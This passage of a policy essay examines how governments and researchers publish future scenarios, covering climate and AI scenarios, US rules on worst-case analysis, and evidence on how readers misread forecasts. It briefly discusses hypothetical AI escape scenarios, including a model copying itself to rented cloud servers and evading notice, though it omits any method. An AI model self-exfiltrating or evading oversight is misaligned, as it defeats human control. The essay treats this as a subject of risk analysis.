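In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the design of seven new scenarios for climate models to run in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had become implausible given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They also removed pathways at the low end that no longer fit what has happened since 2020. The lowest new scenario peaks at about 1.7°C of warming, so none of the seven stays close to 1.5°C throughout.

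The new "High" scenario has emissions "as high as plausible". In it, governments roll back climate policy and stop cooperating, and the cost of renewable energy falls more slowly. Emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's. McSweeney and colleagues put its warming in 2100 at about 3.3°C, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4°C. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not business as usual and that it should not serve as the no-policy baseline for other scenarios, which answers Hausfather and Peters's complaint.

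They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", and admit that this is a subjective judgement. They decline to attach probabilities because doing so would require choices that climate researchers do not agree on. But they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than the ones in between, which is a partial ranking that neither the UK nor the OECD offered for AI.

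*The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that without a formal assessment of plausibility, nobody can tell how the group identified the highest plausible scenario. The objection has some merit. The group sent drafts to about 80 advisers, held public reviews and gives reasons for its choices, but "non-negligible" could mean one chance in 20 or one in 1,000.

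In the High scenario, the world burns considerably more fossil fuel over the century than its known reserves, meaning deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept this because the total is still well below estimates of all resources, including undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to extract today. They also leave out damage from climate change, so that researchers who study the damage do not count it twice. In a world more than 3°C warmer, though, the damage might well slow the economy and cut emissions. They therefore call High plausible only on the assumption, which will not hold, that warming does no harm.

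Dropping the emissions pathway did not rule out the warming associated with it. The range for the new High scenario reaches 4.4°C, slightly above the IPCC's old best estimate for RCP8.5. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* notes that warming could still exceed 4°C if the climate proves more sensitive than expected or if warming releases more carbon. An engineer designing a sea wall might therefore keep a 4°C case even though the emissions scenario behind it was dropped.

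The latest climate scenarios lowered the top of the range for the first time, as bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026) reported. President Trump said "good riddance" and falsely claimed that the UN's top climate committee, the IPCC, had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC no longer makes emissions scenarios. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new set, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 but had become so because emissions growth slowed. A publisher that drops a scenario can make the decision harder to misread by stating the date of the original judgement, what has changed since, and which outcomes remain possible.

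Regular replacement also keeps a set of scenarios from becoming outdated. According to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), the previous set used data that ended in 2015, so by 2021 several of its projected years had already passed.

### The US order on unlikely scenarios

Politicians can also restrict which scenarios officials use. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, criticises federal agencies for using RCP8.5. It describes the scenario's assumptions as highly unlikely, citing coal use that exceeds estimates of recoverable reserves. In the new High scenario, fossil fuel use also exceeds known reserves, so officials who rely on it may face the same complaint.

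The operative rule, section 4(e), requires federal employees to be transparent about the likelihood of the assumptions and scenarios they use. Under the same section, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" in decisions only "where required by law or otherwise pertinent to the agency's action".

The order restricts only reliance on such scenarios in decision-making, so an agency may still model or publish an extreme scenario. The exception for anything "pertinent" is broad, and a stress test is arguably pertinent to any plan that has to survive a crisis. Read literally, the word "and" also limits the restriction to scenarios that are both highly unlikely and overly precautionary, and the order defines neither term.

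Nobody can show whether an AI take-off is highly unlikely. An official could meet the duty of transparency by publishing the range of expert estimates and explaining why they differ. A more cautious official might treat a scenario without an agreed probability as if it were highly unlikely, and leave it out to avoid being accused of relying on something far-fetched. The order does not require this, but it does not protect officials from that accusation.

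The order's other example of misuse is a better argument for the rule. The National Marine Fisheries Service had based a decision affecting the Maine lobster fishery on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale. According to the order, the agency itself thought the projection was "very likely" wrong. The decision would have imposed large costs on the fishery, but a federal appeals court overturned it because the search for a worst case had skewed how the agency treated the evidence.

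The order favours disclosure elsewhere. Section 4(b) tells agencies to publish the data, analyses and models behind scientific information that will clearly and substantially affect important policies. If an agency restricted AI because of a modelled catastrophe, it would ordinarily have to publish the model. But section 8(b) lets the head of an agency decide whether the order applies to military, foreign affairs, national security or homeland security work, where much of the government's planning for advanced AI is likely to take place. Outsiders cannot sue to enforce the order, and each agency investigates violations itself, under a senior political appointee.

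### From the worst case to credible evidence

American environmental law has a longer record of officials deciding which catastrophes to analyse. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a rule for cases where important information was missing. An agency that could not get the information, or could get it only at exorbitant cost, could still go ahead, but it had to include a worst-case analysis and say how likely that case was.

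In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court enforced the duty, holding that the Army Corps of Engineers should have analysed the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo of oil in Galveston Bay, even though the Corps considered the event too remote. Supporters of the rule argued that an improbable disaster can still be worth avoiding, which is why people keep nuclear power plants out of city centres. Opponents complained that an agency could always imagine something worse and could not know when it had done enough.

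In 1986 the Council replaced the rule with one that no longer required agencies to look for the worst case. An agency that lacked information now had to state what was missing and why it mattered, summarise the existing credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects using generally accepted scientific methods. It still had to consider low-probability catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and the analysis was "not based on pure conjecture" and "within the rule of reason".

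The Supreme Court upheld the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a proposed ski resort in Washington State and its effects on mule deer. A lower court had ordered the Forest Service to prepare a worst-case analysis. The justices unanimously held that NEPA itself had never required one and that the Council had good reason to drop the requirement, because overemphasising highly speculative harms could distort decisions.

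Neither version now binds the government as a whole. In February 2025 the Council issued a rule removing all its NEPA regulations, effective that April, and it finalized the removal in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures and the Act itself, which since 2023 has referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

### Applying the 1986 test to a take-off

The 1986 environmental rule is useful for examining a scenario such as Take-Off, although it never governed AI policy. Under the three-part test proposed earlier, a scenario needs a causal path, early signs and a decision. The environmental rule also requires judging how good the evidence is, which differs from one step of the scenario to the next.

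| Step in the scenario | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI | Passes, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |
| Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, until AI outperforms experts | Models of the feedback loop, which disagree about how far a shortage of computing power would slow it | More than conjecture, but no generally accepted method |
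| AI reaches that level from 2029 | Trends that depend heavily on the choice of starting year | Fails as a date |
| China nationalises its AI sector, and a leaked memo reveals an escape attempt | None for these particular events | Conjecture, useful only as illustration |

An agency following the rule would therefore report the first step as an established effect and the second as a possible catastrophe, give the evidence for each, and leave out the date and the memo. The rule of reason would also limit how much it wrote. A take-off deserves careful analysis in a decision about whether AI companies must report the pace of their research, but hardly any in a decision about buying a chatbot for a tax office.

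The rule first required agencies to obtain missing information when the cost was reasonable. For an AI take-off, a few companies hold most of the missing information, and collecting it would probably cost far less than preparing heavily for the wrong future. An agency that applied the test honestly might spend less effort debating whether to include the scenario and more on getting the data.

A test based on existing evidence works less well for a technology that changes quickly. Someone who applied it in 2023 would have had far less evidence for even the first step. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that ignoring catastrophes such as runaway AI because nobody can quantify their likelihood could seriously skew an analysis. The 1986 wording allows agencies to consider some of these catastrophes, since evidence that one step is possible can be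 credible even when nobody has seen the whole sequence, but an agency that required a past example of the catastrophe would exclude every unprecedented one.

### Global Trends

Between 1997 and 2021, the US intelligence community published a long-range report called *Global Trends* about every four years. The 2008 edition warned of a pandemic caused by a new respiratory disease. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, cancelled the next edition after her staff had reviewed a draft, and closed the Strategic Futures Group that wrote it.

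The *Fact Sheet* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives the official reason, stating that Gabbard's team found that the draft broke "professional analytic tradecraft standards" to promote a political agenda that ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities. It also accuses the group as a whole of neglecting its purpose and serving a "deep state".

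Critics gave a different account. Former officials told the *New York Times* that the draft's treatment of climate change as a threat had become an obstacle to the administration's agenda and its support for fossil fuels. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* relays their account and a response from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who denied that the report had ever pursued a political agenda and said that its loss could leave the country unprepared for threats such as climate change.

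The official explanation makes two complaints about the draft, and they need different evidence. The first is that the draft broke standards for analysis. Intelligence agencies have written standards on matters such as explaining uncertainty and separating assumptions from judgements, so Gabbard's team could have named the ones it allegedly broke and quoted the passages. The fact sheet does neither. The second complaint, that the draft conflicted with the president's priorities, is not evidence of bad analysis, because a sound assessment of the next 20 years might conflict with any president's priorities. Still, the critics include people who served the previous administration, when much of the work was done. Because the draft is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it was good.

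Closing the group may matter more than withholding the draft. A later administration could declassify the draft in a day. But a new edition takes months of work and usually comes out early in a presidential term, so a new president would have to rebuild the team almost immediately to keep to the old schedule. Until someone rebuilds it, nobody will model the futures the group would have studied for its next edition.

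### Late and shortened reports in Britain

In January 2026 the UK government published an assessment of how the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten national security. It warned of food shortages, migration and conflict, and identified regions that matter especially to Britain, including the Amazon and the Himalayas. British newspapers had reported that the government planned to release it in autumn 2025, but that the prime minister's office stopped it because it was too negative. They also reported that the published version was shorter than the internal one.

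If those reports are accurate, officials held the assessment back because of how its conclusions would sound, not because they thought its scenarios implausible. The assessment describes a "realistic possibility" that some ecosystems, such as coral reefs in South East Asia, will start to collapse from 2030. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of roughly 40 to 50 per cent. How the conclusions would sound is a very poor reason to withhold a scenario judged nearly as likely as not. The delay of a few months probably changed few decisions about coral reefs. The cuts matter more, because readers cannot tell whether officials removed sensitive intelligence or merely alarming conclusions.

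The first UK AI scenarios were delayed in a different way. The Government Office for Science prepared them quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. In October it published a companion paper, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which drew on the same evidence and many of the same experts. The paper set out the main uncertainties and appears to have included short outlines of the scenarios. The full report is dated January 2024, and its government web page shows an update on 28 April 2025, when the complete narratives became available there.

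The public therefore knew about the main risks in time for the summit but did not have the detailed stories, the scores for each scenario or the results of a small exercise in which members of the public discussed the scenarios. Participants in that exercise had put safety ahead of AI capability, which would have been useful to know while governments were negotiating. There is no obvious sign that officials held the report back because of its contents. But delay can do as much damage as suppression when the subject changes this fast, and the Office had warned that parts of the scenarios might soon become dated.

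A short early version is often a good compromise. It gives outsiders the conclusions while they can still use them and gives the authors time to check the rest. It works only if the publisher says that a fuller version exists and when to expect it.

### Publishing the conclusion without the instructions

The strongest reason to withhold part of a scenario is that publishing it would help someone cause the harm, which is a separate concern from whether the scenario is plausible. The more realistic an attack is, the more dangerous its details are and the more the public needs to know that it is possible. A publisher that withholds the whole scenario to keep those details secret also fails to warn the public.

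A report can usually tell policymakers what they need to know without publishing details that could help cause the harm. In the earlier scenario, an AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. The public version could say that the copy might run for weeks before anyone noticed and that no agency has clear authority to shut it down. It could leave out which providers fail to check their customers and how the model would get past the checks. Legislators would learn that they need to give an agency new powers, and cloud companies could receive the rest in confidence.

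The 2025 science order contains a similar exception. Agencies must generally publish influential models, but not the risk models they use to choose enforcement targets. A tax authority can explain how much revenue it expects to lose to fraud without revealing which patterns trigger an audit. In both cases, the test is whether the detail would help a wrongdoer more than it would help a reader judge the conclusion.

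Some details support a finding but could also help someone cause harm. For example, the evidence that a model can help design a pathogen may be an experiment that shows how to do it. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic had a similar problem with commercially sensitive evidence. METR disclosed the redactions, so readers can place less weight on the conclusion. Removing the evidence without saying so and presenting the finding as if everyone could check it would have been worse.

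When a publisher has to remove evidence, independent experts with access to the full version can check whether the public summary is faithful to it, and they should be free to say if it is not. The publisher should also state what kind of material it removed and why, so that it cannot use security as a pretext for removing politically embarrassing material.

Secrecy can also have a time limit. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in software, normally gives the company responsible 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the technical details. The delay protects users at first, and the deadline puts pressure on a company that has done nothing. A government could similarly keep the details of a gap in its legal powers confidential while it drafts a remedy, then release them on a fixed date. A time limit would not suit a method for making a pathogen, which can't be patched and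 may be as dangerous in ten years as it is today.

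## How readers and officials interpret published scenarios

The commonest objection to publishing scenarios is that readers will mistake them for forecasts. The argument has four steps:

1. A scenario needs detail to be useful, but detail makes a story feel more likely while actually making it less likely.
2. Readers remember the outcome and forget the condition.
3. A label such as "not a prediction" does not correct either mistake.
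4. Readers therefore think the outcome more likely than the publisher does, and they stop trusting the publisher if it never happens.

Psychologists have studied the effect of detail for more than 40 years. Hardly anyone has tested the label, although publishers rely on it heavily.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

Each extra detail in a story is another thing that has to come true. Suppose an official gives an AI take-off a 20 per cent chance, thinks China would nationalise its AI sector in 30 per cent of take-offs, and expects a leaked memo about an escape attempt in 10 per cent of those cases. The chance of all three is

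0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006

or 0.6 per cent. However convincing the memo is, the story that includes it cannot be more likely than a take-off alone.

People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Asked which was more probable, 85 per cent chose "bank teller and active feminist" over "bank teller".

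Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 of them at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by that suspension. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

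It isn't obvious which group was further from the truth. The forecasters who read about Poland may have guessed too high because the story was vivid. But the others may have guessed too low because they could not think of anything that would cause a suspension, in which case the extra detail was useful. Supporters of "dark speculation" want stories to work this way, by making people consider a danger they had overlooked.

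Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) gives clearer evidence that scenarios can push estimates too high. Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for the future of Japan and of Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. The possible outcomes were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but after the exercise the totals were well above that. Experts who drew on many different ideas were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research, but here they inflated their estimates more than those who relied on one big theory. They probably found it easier to imagine how each story could come true.

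This kind of inflation can change a decision. An official who reads three AI scenarios might give slow progress a 50 per cent chance, continued progress 45 and take-off 35. In the earlier example of a government choosing how much to prepare, 35 per cent is just enough to justify heavy preparation. But the three figures add up to 130 per cent. Scaling them down to total 100 gives take-off about 27 per cent, and moderate preparation becomes the better choice.

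Asking for counts instead of percentages also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a health survey of men. When they asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, 65 per cent of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25 per cent did. Counting people seems to make it easier to see that the second group is part of the first. A publisher could likewise ask readers to imagine 100 possible versions of 2030 and divide them among the scenarios.

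### Forgetting the condition

Even climate scientists do not always distinguish predictions from projections. Under the IPCC's definitions, a prediction describes a probable development and a projection describes a possible one. When Bray and von Storch surveyed climate scientists for *"Prediction" or "Projection"?* (2009), about 29 per cent associated projections with probable developments, and about 20 per cent associated predictions with possible ones.

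The survey asked what scientists meant by two words, so it cannot show whether anyone forgets a condition after reading a report. But if a large minority of specialists do not use "projection" in its official sense, newspaper readers are unlikely to infer from that word alone that an outcome depends on an assumption. Specialists did lose track of a condition with RCP8.5, which many researchers came to treat as "business as usual".

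For AI, the closest evidence comes from workshops on the UK's first set of scenarios. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) commissioned the research company Thinks to run them with 32 members of the public in three locations. Each attended one workshop in person and a second online. Facilitators explained at the start that the scenarios showed risks that might arise without new regulation. Throughout the first workshop, they also reminded participants that more positive futures were plausible but had been left out deliberately.

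| Scenario | How plausible participants found it |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible; some thought it was already starting to happen |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable, including the public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible if the government does not regulate AI well |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Opinions varied; some found it quite plausible because AI was moving so fast |
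| AI Disappoints | Divided; some remembered earlier hype that came to nothing, while others expected society to keep pushing AI forward |

Participants thought the "Wild West" scenario depended on poor regulation, but they called the workforce scenario inevitable. They seem to have forgotten that this scenario was also conditional. The government had deliberately left new policy out of it, and participants themselves wanted the government to regulate companies and pay for retraining.

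The scenarios may not have caused that belief. Participants had expressed more concern than excitement about AI before they read the scenarios, and job losses were already a familiar worry. Thinks did not compare them with people who had read no scenarios, and GO-Science acknowledges that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked. Participants were also divided over "AI Disappoints", which shows that they did not accept everything they read.

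A small difference in wording may also have affected how participants reacted. In the report's main summary of the "Knife's Edge" scenario, one AI system may have become so capable that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses. In the table of participants' views, the system may be able to bypass its safety measures, a different and more frightening claim. One participant worried that AI would "get smarter than you and can bypass security". If the workshop materials used the second wording, the participant was reacting to a danger that the main summary does not mention.

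### Labels and probability words

No experiment appears to have tested whether the sentence "these are not predictions" changes how likely readers think a scenario is. Research on the IPCC's probability terms comes closest. The IPCC's reports define each term numerically, so that "very likely" means a chance above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" a chance below 10 per cent.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers varied widely, and most were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended for phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely". Giving readers access to the IPCC's definitions did not solve the problem, but they interpreted the phrases more accurately when the sentence itself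 included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Answers were again too close to 50 per cent, and putting the numbers beside the words again helped.

If a government called an AI take-off "very unlikely", many readers would therefore assume a probability above the 10 per cent it meant. Readers in these studies relied on their own sense of the words even when they had a correct definition available. A reader who has just read ten pages set in an imagined 2030 may likewise disregard a "not a prediction" disclaimer on page two, though a disclaimer is simpler than a table of probabilities and might work better.

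Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) quoted the government's chief scientific adviser saying that the UK's 2026 scenarios were not predictions, and explained how officials could test policies against them. But it also reported that the government "expects" the market for the most capable AI to remain highly concentrated. The Government Office for Science had worded this and other key findings like predictions while asking readers not to treat them as such, so the journalist's reading was natural. Readers are unlikely to heed a disclaimer when the text below it contradicts it.

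### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some publishers worry that people will trust them less if they admit how little they know. Whether this happens depends largely on how they express their uncertainty.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this with short texts in the style of news articles. Some participants read a single figure, such as net migration of 101,000 people from the EU to the UK. Others also read a range of 68,000 to 132,000, or a sentence explaining that the exact figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower.

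Across four online experiments with 4,249 participants, expressing uncertainty as a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while expressing it in a vague sentence lowered trust by 0.55. The range had no clear effect on trust in the people responsible for the figure, but the sentence reduced it by 0.21 standard deviations. People's existing views on immigration affected how much they trusted the migration figure, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

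The researchers also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9 per cent, others saw "an estimated 3.9%", and others saw the estimate with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent. Trust did not differ clearly between the versions. But with about 510 readers for each version, the experiment had roughly a one-in-three chance of missing an effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

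Readers seem to notice that a figure has a range but pay little attention to its width, a weakness that matters more for AI. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some readers and doubled it for others, and found no clear difference in how uncertain people thought the figure was. A publisher that gives take-off a chance of 5 to 50 per cent may therefore convey little more doubt than one that gives 5 to 10 per cent. The word "estimated" had even less effect than a range, and did not make readers think the figure more uncertain.

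These experiments concerned present facts, and people might be more forgiving of uncertainty about the future because nobody can know it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested both. In 12 countries, 10,519 people read that about 17 per cent of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 would need hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, used current and projected COVID-19 deaths, and the range had only a minimal effect on trust in the projections too. Statements that mentioned uncertainty without quantifying it could reduce trust in both the numbers and their source.

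Kerr and colleagues, however, cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted scientists less after reading a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after reading a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 per cent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Opposite reactions among readers can therefore produce an average effect near zero.

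A statement such as "the future of AI is deeply uncertain" is closer to the vague sentence than to the range. This is a modest reason for publishers to give numbers when they have them, but not to make them up, since a false range might earn trust that the publisher does not deserve.

### False alarms

The last step of the misreading argument is that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Tornado warnings are a good field test of this because they are common and the results of ignoring one can be measured.

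Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for other influences on casualties, they found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties just by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes, because the extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit.

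*Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found a weaker effect. In its survey of Carolina coast residents after two hurricanes in 1996, earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated. Hurricane forecasts come days ahead, and residents can follow the storm's path on television, so they can see why a warning was reasonable even if the storm turned away. People who shelter from a tornado that never appears have much less information for judging whether the warning was reasonable.

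AI scenarios are hard to judge in hindsight. Suppose a publisher releases 20 independent scenarios and correctly gives each a 5 per cent chance. On average, 19 of them will not happen, and there is a 36 per cent chance that none will (0.95²⁰). If the publisher included the probabilities, readers could see that such a result was normal. Without them, readers in 2030 might be unable to tell 20 sound warnings from 20 foolish ones.

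Stating probabilities may also encourage people to act. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. A computer advised them, and sometimes recommended salting when it turned out to be unnecessary. Slightly reducing these false alarms had no clear effect on how often people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and improved their decisions.

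Readers who forget that a projection was conditional will see a false alarm even if the condition was never met. *AI 2027* is especially likely to be misread this way because the date is in its title. Its lead author's median date had already moved to 2028 when it was published, so even the lead author thought the events would probably take longer. Few people who know only the title will know this, and many may decide at the end of 2027 that the authors were wrong about everything.

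These comparisons have limits. People hear tornado warnings several times a year and act on them within minutes, whereas an AI scenario is published once and requires no action from most readers. Nobody has measured whether a failed AI scenario makes people ignore the next one.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Some critics worry instead that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with short introductions about extinction risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

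The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third study, which had more participants. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

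This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary people forget about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about newspapers or governments, where attention is more limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction cannot spend it on biased hiring software, even if its members worry about both. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than reading a long scenario.

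Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They tested messages with 1,063 respondents and recommend emphasising nearer harms, including lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, which gives them a practical reason to find out what works but also a stake in the recommendation. Their finding is about what moves people to act and does not show which risks are larger.

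In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang told American adults that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates did surprisingly little to increase support for policies such as retraining workers.

AI specialists' minds are also hard to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* reports a survey in which participants with training or work experience in machine learning rated their agreement with statements before and after a short reading. None of the readings significantly changed whether they thought AI risk should be a priority, and other questions gave the same result. Many had probably seen the arguments before, and a long scenario might affect them more than a short text.

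More personal stories can have larger effects. In *The As-If Machine (2026)*, participants worked with an AI system to write personalized simulations of a long-term risk. The topics were cuts in science funding and satellite cybersecurity, and both risks came to feel closer. Policy attitudes changed less reliably. For satellites, attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations compared with a ready-made story and 0.67 compared with a placebo task. For science funding, the same comparisons showed shifts of only 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 shift was not statistically significant.

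The simulations worked even for people who disliked AI. But specific details made a story both more vivid and easier to dispute. For example, a reader who knows that a government department would never write the memo in a scenario may also dismiss the danger the scenario describes. So detail does not always make people more credulous, contrary to a simple version of the misreading argument.

None of these experiments tested a full set of AI scenarios like the UK's. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give everyone the same five scenarios, include the disclaimer for a random half, and ask each person how likely a take-off was. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations requires about 16/d² people in each group, or about 700 for an effect of 0.15. A week later, researchers could ask the same people what had to happen before the take-off, to see whether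 they remembered the condition.

### Attention and use in government

Evidence that officials have read a scenario is much easier to find than evidence that they have changed a decision because of it.

Most of the public record on the UK's 2026 scenarios is about how they are meant to be used. Global Government Forum lists six steps the report recommends to departments, including asking how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, deciding what to monitor, and finding where their plans would fail. These steps are reasonable, but the list doesn't show whether any department has taken them.

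The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios and used them, but no department appears to have published an account of changing a budget, law or plan because of the exercise. Some changes may be confidential, and good planning often leaves little trace, but nobody outside government can tell whether the scenarios improved a decision.

*AI 2027* quickly reached the US vice president. In May 2025 JD Vance told *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if the risks became too great, Vance said he did not know and worried that China would carry on if America stopped.

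The scenario presents the race with China as a major cause of disaster, but a reader who already fears losing that race can finish the story still opposed to slowing down. In one of RAND's crisis games, players' advice likewise depended on what they already believed about AGI. Vance's remarks show that a scenario can get a very senior politician's attention, but not that it changed his mind, and nobody has publicly traced a US policy to it.

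Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because few forecasts show what a decision would change. They draw this lesson from experience rather than from an experiment. They expect senior officials to have to coordinate any effort to link forecasts to decisions, because this seldom happens by itself.

Estimating how a policy would change a risk might help officials decide whether to adopt it. Suppose forecasters estimate that a dangerous AI system has a 20 per cent chance of escaping notice, and that compulsory reporting would reduce the chance to 12 per cent. A minister can then compare that reduction with the cost of the rules. The estimates might be wrong, but they give officials something specific to argue about.

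Linking forecasts to choices may still not be enough. Sarma and colleagues also observe that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone has caused a dramatic change in policy. Officials did little even in response to capabilities that had already been demonstrated. A government may lack the staff, legal powers or political support to respond, and a better forecast will not provide those.

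Departments could make it possible to measure how scenarios are used. Before a stress test, a team could write down its plan, its budget and what would make it change either. Afterwards, it could record what it changed and why. Publishing even part of this record would be much more informative than a count of downloads.

### Choosing how to present a scenario

The evidence supports putting the condition and any probability in the same sentence as the outcome. The IPCC studies found that numbers printed beside probability words helped readers more than definitions given elsewhere. Journalists who copy only that sentence will also copy the condition. A publisher with a defensible range should print it and say in words whether it is wide, since readers may not notice.

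A publisher should be strict about detail in a scenario. A step that explains how an AI system could get out of control, or that identifies a decision someone could make, is worth including even if it makes the story feel more likely. Invented memos and newspaper headlines are mostly decoration. They may hold a reader's attention, but they make the whole story less likely to happen and give sceptics something to attack. A publisher that keeps them could set them apart from the main text, so that readers can see which parts the argument needs.

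Readers of a set of scenarios could also divide 100 points among them, keeping some for futures that none of them describes. The probabilities could then not add up to more than 100%, though individual estimates could still be wrong. For the UK set, readers should divide the points among slow progress, continued progress and take-off rather than among the five stories, which overlap.

The summary of a take-off scenario might begin like this, using a hypothetical panel estimate: "If automated research speeds up AI progress from 2028, which our panel gave a 5 to 20 per cent chance, AI could outperform experts at nearly all cognitive work by 2030. The leaked memo is our invention." This opening is duller than a fictional news report from the future, and fewer people might read it. A publisher that wants the larger audience can still publish the news report, but it should put those two sentences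 at the top and keep the year out of the title.

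## How a published scenario can change events

People who read an AI scenario can act on it, and their actions can make the outcome more or less likely. Merton described both effects in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief and leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. In Merton's main example, set in 1932, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent and rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because it cannot repay everyone at once. In a footnote, Merton called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", one that changes behaviour so much that the predicted event never happens. It is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy.

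Merton could call the rumour false because the bank was solvent. Nobody can check a scenario for 2030 in that way, so it is more useful to compare how likely the outcome is with and without publication. Publication is self-fulfilling if it makes the outcome more likely and self-defeating if it makes it less likely.

A forecast can become inaccurate because people act on it. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 40 per cent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points of announced probability prompt precautions that cut the real chance by 5 points. Announcing 40 per cent lowers the chance to 20 per cent, while announcing 20 per cent lowers it to 30. Only a forecast of about 27 per cent stays accurate after people respond to it, since 40 − 0.5 × 27 is about 27.

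A conditional projection stays accurate when readers act on it if its condition accounts for their response. For example, "Without new precautions, the chance is 40 per cent" is still accurate if readers take new precautions.

### Telling a successful warning from a false one

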